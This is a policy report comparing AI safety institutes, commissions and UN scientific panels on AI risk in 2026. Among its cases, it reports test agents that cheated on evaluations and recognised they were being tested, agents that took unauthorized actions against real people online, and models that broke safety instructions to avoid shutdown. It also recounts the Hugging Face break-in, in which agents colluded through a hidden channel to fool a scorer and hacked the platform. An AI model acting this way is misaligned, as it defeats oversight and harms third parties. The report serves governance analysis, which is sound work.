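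GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Even allowing for luck, this suggests a true success rate of at least 78%. The institute admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Within eight months, the best models had gone from sometimes beating an easy range to always beating a much harder one. Because two models now solve the harder range every time, testers can't use it to tell which is more dangerous, or how much better the next model is.

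Both tests measured what a model can do when told to attack, but loss of control depends more on what a model does when nobody has asked for harm. In September the institute reported evidence of such behavior that few government commissions could have obtained. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Access by permission

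The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri discuss the consequences in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They consider the institute highly effective, but it relies on companies' goodwill, which was not enough in September 2026.

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration dropped its request after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits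 Times, 2026) took this as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Still, the request had interrupted Britain's main source of evidence, and Britain had no legal remedy.

The institute has not asked for legal powers in response. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after news of the reversal, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work out good practice with the companies, and this practice could later become formal standards. This makes some sense, because engineers at a company may tell a partner things they would not tell a regulator, and a British law might be hard to enforce against a developer in California. But the voluntary approach gives the institute no recourse if a company refuses to cooperate.

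Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on early access. It could help private British firms become trusted testers and research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. Both would be worthwhile, but the government couldn't use either to find out what an unreleased model can do.

### Short tests and suspicious models

Even a willing company may leave testers little time before a release, and a hurried test usually makes a model look safer than it is, because models do better when they can work for longer. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." The institute now publishes software that keeps testing where a result is uncertain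 and stops where it is stable. This makes better use of a budget but doesn't give testers more time before a release.

The model may also realize that it is being tested. In an experiment that the institute described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a sealed test environment worked out which organization was testing it, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place, despite the researchers' precautions. A model that recognizes a test could behave unusually well, or deliberately do badly so that it seems less dangerous. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In July the institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it did not use.

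The institute's main answer is to read the record of what the model did instead of trusting the score. It has also compared ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose. Neither approach is complete. A long test produces far more text than people can read, so the testers use AI to search it, and a model might hide its intentions from the searching AI too.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026 the institute ran one cyber exercise 122 times, with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute wrote that it had found no resulting harm, but that several cases had come close to causing it. It could not establish to what extent the agents had believed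 they were in a fictional scenario.

The agents may have thought that real people were part of the test. That would be a different reason not to trust them from the usual worry, which is that a model will recognize a test and behave well. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening its controls on internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

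### Findings that bind nobody, and governments that change their minds

If the British institute finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the company, inform ministers and publish a warning, but it can't delay the release. The American center has no power of its own to do so either. Their findings are therefore advisory, like a commission's, although an institute can give advice about a particular model within days.

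A standing institute also has to survive elections, whereas most commissions dissolve before facing one. The British institute continued when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. The American one has had three names and three missions, and its independence is now in doubt. It stopped publishing its test reports in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to have three of the American institute's senior officials report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

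Some critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, but because the center no longer publishes, outsiders can't see whether political pressure has changed a result, which strengthens the critics' case.

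### The American arrangements of June 2026

The US government gained much more influence over model releases in June 2026, though not by strengthening the center. Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He stated in the order that it did not create a licensing requirement.

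On June 12, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not restore the models until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis Lawfare published in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

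CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that by July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models. Developers had previously made that choice themselves, as when Anthropic first offered Mythos to only a handful of partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

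Kratsios had argued in 2018 that ignorance about AI was no excuse for the government to intervene early. Eight years later, he was helping to run the center while the same department took models off the market. The power to remove models may be justified, given what such models can do to a computer network. But there is no public rule for using it, so companies can't know which test results would lead to a ban, and Congress can't tell whether the testers' findings influenced the decision. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. It also hasn't explained how it will check that companies keep the voluntary safety promises they made to Trump in September.

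### The EU AI Office

The European Union, by contrast, has written the powers into law. Its AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

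The office normally asks the provider for documents first. If these don't settle whether the provider has followed the law, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the interface that customers' software uses, or for the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine for the refusal alone. The British institute has no power to penalize refusals. The office can then require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

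These powers have limits too. The law applies only to models offered in the EU, so a developer could avoid it by keeping a model out of that market. The office also has to follow a legal procedure and defend its decisions in court, which takes longer than sending test results to a cooperative company. By early December it had held the powers for only four months, and the Commission was reportedly planning its first formal investigations, of Anthropic and OpenAI. It is too early to say whether compulsory access produces better evidence than voluntary access.

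### The other institutes and their network

Ten other countries have organizations like the British institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Most are smaller, and several focus more on writing guidance or funding research than on testing unreleased models.

- *Japan* set up its institute in February 2024 within a government information technology agency. It has published guides on how companies should evaluate their systems and attack them to find weaknesses.
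- *Singapore* gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024. It has taken a particular interest in how models behave in different languages.
- *South Korea* opened its institute in November 2024 inside a public electronics research institute.
- *Canada* started one the same month, with C$50 million over five years, and relies heavily on academic researchers.
- *India* announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads its work among universities and other partners.

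Ten members, including the EU but not India, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members have tried to agree on how to test models, because two institutes may reach different conclusions about the same model if they give it different instructions or amounts of computing time.

In a joint exercise that the network described in July 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking. The Singapore-led group worked in nine languages and also examined how well a model could judge another model's behavior, a common shortcut when there are too many results for people to read. The participants were more interested in the problems they met during testing than in the scores, because methods for testing agents were still new.

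The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices. Members also cooperate in pairs, and the British institute made agreements with Australia in May and Germany in June. The network can't compel companies to provide models or governments to act on test results. China is not a member, so British and American testers had no Chinese counterpart in the network to consult when they assessed the dangers of Kimi K3.

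## International panels and reports on AI risk

Governments can read the same research on AI even if they don't test models together. They have done this for climate change since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel reviews thousands of published studies, and delegates from its 195 member governments then approve the summary line by line. France and Canada proposed a similar panel for AI in 2018. Instead, Britain commissioned a scientific report in 2023, and a United Nations (UN) panel first met in March 2026.

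### The French and Canadian plan

Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he released the French AI strategy, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. On June 7, a few weeks after Kissinger's essay appeared online, Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called for a study group of experts from government, industry and civil society, according to Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*. In December they announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Trudeau said the panel could become "a global point of reference" for research results and best practices.

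The two countries then had trouble finding partners. In May 2019 France's digital minister, Cédric O, said they were working to bring in others, "especially within the G7" (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). The Trump administration had dismissed the idea and joined only in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's uses of AI.

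By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. The French statement in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* generously presented this as the fulfillment of the 2018 appeal. The Partnership's experts ran projects in working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation. Nobody had the job that gives the IPCC its influence, which is to tell every government regularly what the research as a whole shows. The original mandate had already made that job less clear by also asking the panel to convene international AI initiatives. China was not a member. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

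### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 wanted a review of the science on advanced AI. Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. The British AI institute provided the secretariat, and Britain promised to keep doing so until the countries found a permanent home for the project, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

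Each of the 30 countries invited to the summit could nominate an adviser, as could the UN, the OECD and the European Union. Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil a professor at the University of São Paulo. Australia had still not named anyone in July 2025, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

The advisers comment on the text but can't veto it. Under the UK government's published rules for the first edition, the chair makes the final decision on the scope, writers, content and wording. This is a fast way to produce a readable report, and Bengio's team published an interim version within six months. It also puts a lot of trust in one person. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so readers who think the danger is exaggerated might suspect him of writing his own opinion into the text.

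Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of their opinions, usually without attributing them. Readers learn that a dispute exists but can't judge how many experts are on each side. Publishing dissenting opinions, as the Bundestag does, would help.

### What the editions concluded about loss of control

In the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, Yoshua Bengio's team reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it worth attention because the harm would be so great.

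Within months the team decided that one report a year was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced shorter "Key Updates". The October 2025 update covered reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and presented new evidence that such models may be difficult to monitor and control. The next update, on risk management, described progress in training models to resist attacks and in monitoring them.

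The second full edition, published on February 3, 2026, still concluded that current systems could not cause loss of control, but it had better evidence of behavior that might lead to it. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* reported that models had become more capable of undermining oversight, for example by finding loopholes in evaluations. Bengio said that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*). Much of this evidence came from situations researchers had set up deliberately, so it showed what models could do more than how often they would do it in ordinary use.

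The second International AI Safety Report also expressed more doubt than the first about methods for assessing AI models. Tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves afterwards, and developers often keep important information to themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

The 2026 edition is largely about American products, but TIME reported that the United States withheld its support. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 nations, one fewer than Britain had invited.

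### The UN creates a panel

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. It worked much like a commission, with temporary members who addressed the single question of how countries should cooperate in governing AI. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations. Unusually, the General Assembly agreed to both ideas that September and worked out the details by the following August.

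The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may not study military AI.

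The General Assembly adopted this text without a vote on August 26, 2025. The United States could easily have asked for one. That same morning it requested a vote on an unrelated resolution and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States objected on February 12, 2026, when the Assembly had to approve the 40 members Guterres had picked from about 2,600 candidates, and the American delegate demanded a recorded vote.

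The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favor. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links to a large state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Chinese delegate wanted the panel to make help for developing countries a "core issue". The British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion.

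Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", the Inquirer reported. The panel can't dictate anything, since under its terms it can't even recommend policies. But she had also objected to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. She had a point about the Dialogue, because in 2027 its chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI, which could be an early step toward international rules.

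Two Americans, the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel anyway, as did two scientists from China. The panel brings American and Chinese scientists together, as Kissinger and Allison had wanted, but it can't discuss arms control.

### The UN panel's first report

Bengio became co-chair along with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members worked for about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on July 1, 2026.

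The panel's 40 members were chosen for balance, yet their wording on loss of control was surprisingly strong. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", that there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them are accumulating. In laboratory tests, models had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel thought existing oversight was inadequate for a model that pretends to share its trainers' aims or hides what it can do. It also noted that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and people may find it harder to control systems that could eventually outsmart them.

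In their summary, the panel members did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. They affirmed that they broadly agreed with the text, but no member had to endorse every point. When two studies conflict, they generally cite both. For example, one study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and another found almost no effect in Denmark. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, though it could also mean that one of the studies is wrong.

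The UN report is less independent of the International AI Safety Report than it appears. Bengio leads both projects, and the UN panel cites the safety report for some of its main claims, including the claim that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Some of the panel's other evidence is old. It cites a 2015 MIRI paper to support its statement, in a later chapter, that methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped. The problem in that paper is still unsolved, but a 2015 paper can't show what researchers had achieved by 2026.

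The panel also depends on donations. The General Assembly told the UN to support it "within existing resources", and the donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

### How these bodies differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary, line by line | No, the chair decides | No, the members decide |
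| How long does a report take? | About eight years for the last full set | About a year, with shorter updates | A year; three months for the first |
| Does it need company data? | Seldom | Yes, but it can't demand any | Yes, but it can't demand any |

A government can't easily dismiss a sentence about the climate that it has already approved, but no government has approved any sentence of either AI report. Before the UN settled the rules for its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise. A council of governments could have added dissenting footnotes to the panel's yearly report and amended its wording by a two-thirds vote. This would have prevented any single country from blocking a finding but allowed a large bloc to rewrite one. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea, and given how the United States voted in February, the panel probably got a clearer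 text without it.

Both AI reports come out far faster than the IPCC's, but they are still too slow. The UN panel gave 45% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the model had access to tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable. More seriously, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the month the panel published, and the report does not cover it. The panel can issue short briefs on particular subjects between its yearly reports. It has planned several, including ones on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well existing rules work, but none on loss of control.

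The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may get it too late for action to help. Faster reports ease the dilemma but can't remove it, because researchers still have to observe a danger before anyone can review their findings.

An IPCC author can check a claim about rising temperatures against public records from weather stations and satellites, but outsiders have no such records for checking a claim about an unreleased AI model. The UN panel wrote that even government experts mainly see "the testing data that developers choose to share". A panel that only reads published work sees even less. The British institute can run its own tests when a company lets it.

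### Does AI need an IPCC?

The best argument for an international panel is that most countries can't assess a frontier model themselves. The United Nations report says this is true of many rich countries too, and cites an estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Without a panel, a health ministry in Senegal or Chile would have to rely on the companies' claims or on the American and British governments. A shared assessment gives every country the same starting point and may help them reach agreements. United Nations University credits the IPCC with laying the foundation for the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which nearly every country sets its own targets for limiting emissions.

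The Center for Data Innovation opposed the French and Canadian plan. It argued that the IPCC model suits climate science, "where there is an objective truth", but that such a panel can't answer ethical questions about AI or tell countries how much economic disruption to accept in return for progress. This is true, but the IPCC doesn't answer such questions about the climate either. It estimates how much the sea will rise and leaves governments to decide what to spend on preventing it. Whether an AI agent will resist being shut down is also a factual question. The objection is stronger against an international panel on jobs or free speech, where people who agree on the facts may still want different things.

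The climate panel's history is a better reason for doubt. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, governments signed the Paris Agreement 25 years later, and worldwide emissions rose in the meantime. If AI systems became hard to control within a few years, a process of that length would be too slow to help. Line-by-line approval would also let any large government weaken or delay a finding it disliked. There is therefore a good case for a regular shared assessment without the IPCC's approval procedure. The drawback is that governments can ignore the result, as the American government has mostly done.

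### Paris and Bridgetown, November 2026

In November 2026 several governments tried to move from studying the risks together to agreeing on what to do. On November 9 Macron hosted talks with around 50 heads of government, researchers, AI laboratory leaders and others, some of them online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The talks produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, though early press reports counted six countries and ten companies. The signers included Britain, Canada, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

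The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and named loss of control among the risks it should cover. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them, and they saw a role for the network of national institutes in that work. Developers promised to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. This promise is the most useful, because government testers can see little of what happens inside a company before a model is finished.

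Much of the rest of the Call is tentative. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only the developer seems to decide when that is. The signers agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth.

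Two weeks later, on November 23, Guterres asked countries at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing system and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's own statement was mostly about money, calling for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also suggested that regions share pools of computer chips.

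The next day Guterres told the UN Security Council that the scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence, and that they should use it to agree on common standards for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But the first danger he described was military. He warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons and asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the panel can't supply evidence on either.

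Guterres's one-year deadline is ambitious. The UN took eleven months to go from agreeing to create a panel to setting its rules, and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, voted against the panel's members. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported his appeal alongside the agreement that Trump reached with technology executives in September, which relied mainly on self-regulation. The General Assembly will review the panel in the session that begins in September 2027 and may decide whether to continue it. Guterres will have left office by then, because his term ends on December 31, 2026.

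## Commissions, institutes and panels compared

Governments that want advice on AI risk can choose among commissions, AI safety institutes and scientific panels. The table shows what is typical of each. Commissions vary most, because legislators write a new statute for each one and fit its powers to its task, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

| | Commission | AI safety institute | Scientific panel |
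|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A president, government or legislature | A government, usually inside a ministry or agency | A group of governments, or the UN |
| Mandate | A list of questions, often including which laws to pass | Test models and research their risks | Assess published research without prescribing policy |
| Members | Appointed outsiders, sometimes with legislators | Permanent technical staff | Scientists from many countries |
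| Access to unreleased models | None so far | Yes, if the company agrees; the EU AI Office can demand access | None |
| Time to first finding | Six months to more than two years | Days to weeks for one model | Three to six months, then about yearly |
| Product | A report with recommendations, sometimes draft laws | Test results, some of them unpublished, and advice to developers | A report on the state of the evidence |
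| Legal force | None, though a few can issue subpoenas | None in Britain or the US; the EU AI Office can restrict models and fine companies | None |
| Independence from industry | Depends on who picks the members | Public employees, but most need the companies' permission to test | Members declare their interests, but much of the evidence comes from companies |
| Lifespan | Usually one to three years | Open-ended, though a government can change its purpose | Open to renewal |

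The table groups the EU AI Office with the institutes because it can test models, but it is really a regulator. The table excludes select committees because their members can vote on their own advice.

### The differences that matter most

An institute can find out what a model does, while a commission with subpoena power can find out what a company knew about the model and when. These are separate questions because how careful a company is doesn't reliably show whether its model is dangerous. The EU AI Office has the legal power to investigate both but has barely begun to use it.

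Of the three, only commissions normally recommend laws. The General Assembly told the UN panel not to prescribe policy, and the British institute has avoided asking for legal powers, even for itself. A legislator who receives a worrying test result still has to decide whether to ban the model, limit who can use it, or pay to protect the networks it could attack.

All these bodies depend on AI companies, but the remedies differ. Congress can make a commission more independent by appointing different people, while an institute needs a law that gives it a right of access. A panel can do little until companies publish more, which California has started to require of the largest developers.

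One advantage of a commission's short life is that its members have little to lose by annoying a minister or a company, whereas an institute's staff depend on ministers for their budget and on companies for access to new models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many began working together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in search of clues. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, and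 the agents got into five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, thought they had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The victim of an attack sees what happened on its own machines but has to guess the attacker's motive.

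OpenAI was in the best position to know what happened, because it had the records and employed the people who had run the test. It announced the break-in on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26, but it also decided what to leave out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment from the company. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot".

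OpenAI set the terms of the visit. It fixed the dates that the investigators could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the gaps they noted, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also praised the company for inviting them back twice with better data. But investigators who depend on companies to invite them can't be completely independent, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from letting investigators in had influenced decisions about the text.

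State governments could demand evidence. Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to be more transparent (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served its own subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

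The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This claim comes from the side that is suing, and the two counts may rest on different definitions of an incident. If the claim is correct, legal pressure led the company to reveal within weeks incidents it had not disclosed voluntarily.

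California can also ask a judge to order changes, which neither METR nor a commission could do. But it must prove that OpenAI broke state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so even 1,000 proven violations by each of the two defendants would cost $5 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court orders and the state's demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations matter much more.

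By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. However, the attack took place three weeks before the Commission's powers over AI models took effect, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like this one.

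### What each kind of body could have added

METR thinks an incident like this needs a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training had taught the models to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take months and would require deep access to the company. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

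A commission with subpoena power could have investigated everything that OpenAI had placed off limits. It could have demanded the records of the earlier incidents, asked managers under oath whether anyone had warned them, and questioned the rest of the industry. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, complained that the state had singled out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If so, the country needs to know about all the laboratories, and a lawsuit against one company is a poor way to get that information.

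The commission's weakness would have been speed. A commission created on the day OpenAI announced the break-in would have issued its interim report in October 2027 if it had worked at the pace of the National Security Commission on AI. Congressional committees could have started sooner. Congress is still the usual place to launch a federal investigation, according to Brookings' *Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (2016).

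A testing institute could have rerun the experiment with only tasks that were possible, or with the agents' message channel closed, and counted how often the agents still cheated. That might have shown why they cheated, which company emails can't do. The institute could also have checked OpenAI's fixes before the company resumed testing.

Two things would have stood in its way. First, one of the models involved was internal, and the arrangements between institutes and companies focus mainly on models approaching release. A developer may have been running a model for months before a testing team receives it. Second, hundreds of agents behaved in a way that one agent working alone could not have, so an ordinary test of a single agent would have missed it. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and they did not attempt to rerun the whole event.

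A scientific panel could have told us the least about what happened in July, but the most about whether to expect similar break-ins elsewhere. It could have compared the break-in with published cases from other laboratories and explained the pattern to governments that have no testers of their own. But it would have depended on OpenAI and METR publishing first. The UN panel finished its first report a week before the tests began, but it could still write a short brief on the break-in.

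None of this work would settle whether a company should be free to run thousands of agents with hacking skills. Of these bodies, only a commission could propose an answer, but the government might ignore the recommendation.

### Do commissions change policy?

Amy Zegart and another political scientist, Jordan Tama, have studied this question most closely, and their results seem to conflict.

Zegart's count of neglected advice on intelligence comes from *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), which covers 12 unclassified studies published between 1991 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The studies made 514 recommendations, and the table shows what happened to the 340 that concerned the intelligence agencies.

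| Outcome before the attacks | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out in full | 35 | 10% |
| Carried out in part | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 only urged the government to keep studying a problem. The advice was good. Zegart noted in a blog post, *9/11* (2007), that 84% of the 340 recommendations addressed four weaknesses, such as poor information sharing, that investigators later blamed for leaving the country exposed.

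Only six of the 12 studies behind these figures came from commissions, although people cite the figures as the record of commissions. The others came from think tanks and the government, including an FBI strategic plan. In Zegart's tables, the six commissions account for 97 of the 340 recommendations. Since the totals don't show which studies the 35 successes came from, the commissions' rate of full adoption could have been anything from zero to 36%. Zegart was asking whether the agencies had adapted to terrorism, and her evidence that they had not is strong, but it is weaker evidence about commissions.

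Zegart's other research is about commissions. She sorted all 668 that the government created between 1981 and 2001 by their purpose. She classed 61% of those on foreign policy, but only 32% of those on domestic policy, as "information commissions", which work out of public view to give officials new facts or ideas. So most foreign-policy commissions were not created for show. But Zegart told NPR that commissions are "almost worthless in terms of policy impact", though they have great political value (KPBS, *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions*, 2010).

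Tama came to a more favorable view in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), which examines all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He checked whether the government adopted each commission's main proposals, in whole or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

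Tama then tested what separated the influential commissions from the rest. Three conditions helped:

- The government created the commission in response to a crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal.
- The executive branch appointed it, rather than Congress, which takes longer to choose members and tends to choose more partisan ones.
- It had a narrow mandate, so its members could agree more easily and argue for a few clear proposals.

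He thinks commissions usually get their influence from their members' political standing rather than their technical knowledge. When respected people from both parties issue a unanimous report, legislators take it as a sign that a proposal is safe to support. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011), he wrote that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied reported unanimously.

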